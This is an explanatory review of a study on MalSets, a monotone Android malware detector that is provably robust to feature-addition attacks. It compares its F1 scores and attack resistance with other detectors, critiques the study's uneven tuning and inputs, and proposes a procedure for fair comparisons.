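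Many detectors in effect add up evidence for and against an app. If a suspicious permission adds 3 points and each of four harmless features subtracts 1, an attacker can bring the total below zero by adding code. MalSets is monotone, which means that adding features can never lower its malware score. It converts every feature into 200 numbers and keeps only the largest value in each of the 200 positions. If S is the set of features in an app and o is the set that an attacker adds, then

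$$r_j(S \cup o) = \max\big(r_j(S),\, r_j(o)\big) \ge r_j(S)$$

for every position j. The final score is a weighted sum of these values with no negative weights, so it cannot fall either. No attack that only adds features can make MalSets miss an app it had already detected, however clever the search. The proof does not cover attacks that remove or disguise features.

Herzog and colleagues trained each detector on apps from 2021. Every month after that, they gave it labels for 400 new apps that it had classified with low confidence. The table shows average F1 from July 2022 to December 2024 and the success rate of a white-box attack that could add at most 100 fragments.

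| Detector | F1 without an attack | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MalSets without the monotone final layer | 0.481 | 96.5 |
| DRMD | 0.436 | 100 |
| TIF | 0.396 | 100 |
| MalSets | 0.384 | 0 |
| Random forest | 0.383 | 100 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.375 | 100 |
| MonoGBT (also monotone) | 0.239 | 0 |

The guarantee lowers MalSets' F1 by a fifth, because the detector can no longer use harmless features as evidence that an app is safe. It is still far ahead of the earlier monotone detector. Herzog and colleagues also point out that, when there is no attack, it beats ten of the 12 earlier detectors. Only six of those leads are convincing, because the other four are 0.009 or less and MalSets' own F1 varied by about 0.011 between training runs.

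The near-perfect attack success rates against the other detectors are less certain than the zeros, because Herzog and colleagues worked from the recorded effects of each fragment, which do not show whether an app still runs with 100 fragments added. This does not affect the guarantee, which covers all additions, including those that would break the app.

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of tuning. According to the main text, the earlier detectors keep the settings of their public implementations. According to the appendix, the researchers tuned all the detectors on the first six months of 2022. The appendix is probably right, because it lists the settings tried for most of the detectors. The researchers tuned some detectors more than others, trying 50 combinations of settings for LightGBM, 19 for DeepDrebin and six for TIF, and they list no search for the random forest.

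Tuning made a large difference. DeepDrebin's published settings scored 0.06 lower on the tuning months than the best settings found. If that gap carried over to the later months, using the published settings would have increased MalSets' lead from 0.009 to about 0.07. MalSets was just as sensitive to its settings, falling from 0.769 to 0.658 on the tuning months when trained with DeepDrebin's.

The detectors also received different inputs. MalSets uses every feature in an app, while the earlier detectors all used the same 10,000. Herzog and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the monotone detectors 100,000 features, which raised MonoGBT's F1 to 0.282. A simpler relative of MalSets, with the same 100,000 features and no text encoder, reached 0.405, higher than MalSets itself. Herzog and colleagues did not repeat the 100,000-feature test for DRMD, TIF or the other detectors without a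 guarantee.

The choice of dataset can matter even more than tuning. Both this study and the one by Jafari and Shameli-Sendi include a basic neural network from the same 2017 paper, trained on 10,000 DREBIN features. Its F1 without an attack was 0.974 on Malscan, where half the apps are malware and the split is random. It was 0.375 on Hypercube, where about a tenth are malware and the test apps are newer than the original training apps. A score copied from one study into the other's results table would therefore not give a meaningful comparison.

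### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. Record the version and origin of everything borrowed, and the attacker that its constraints assume. Change any rule that does not fit the attacker in the new study, and report scores under both the old and new rules.
2. Before changing anything else, recreate one published score for each borrowed defence, preferably a score under attack.
3. Train and test every defence on the same rows. If the new defence uses extra features, also test it without them, or give them to the others.
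4. Allow each defence the same number of trial settings, chosen on the same validation data. Report the score with the published settings too.
5. Set every decision threshold to the same false-alarm rate.
6. Tune the attack separately for each defence, and include at least one attack that no defence saw in training.
7. Train each defence several times, and release the settings tried and the result for every test input.
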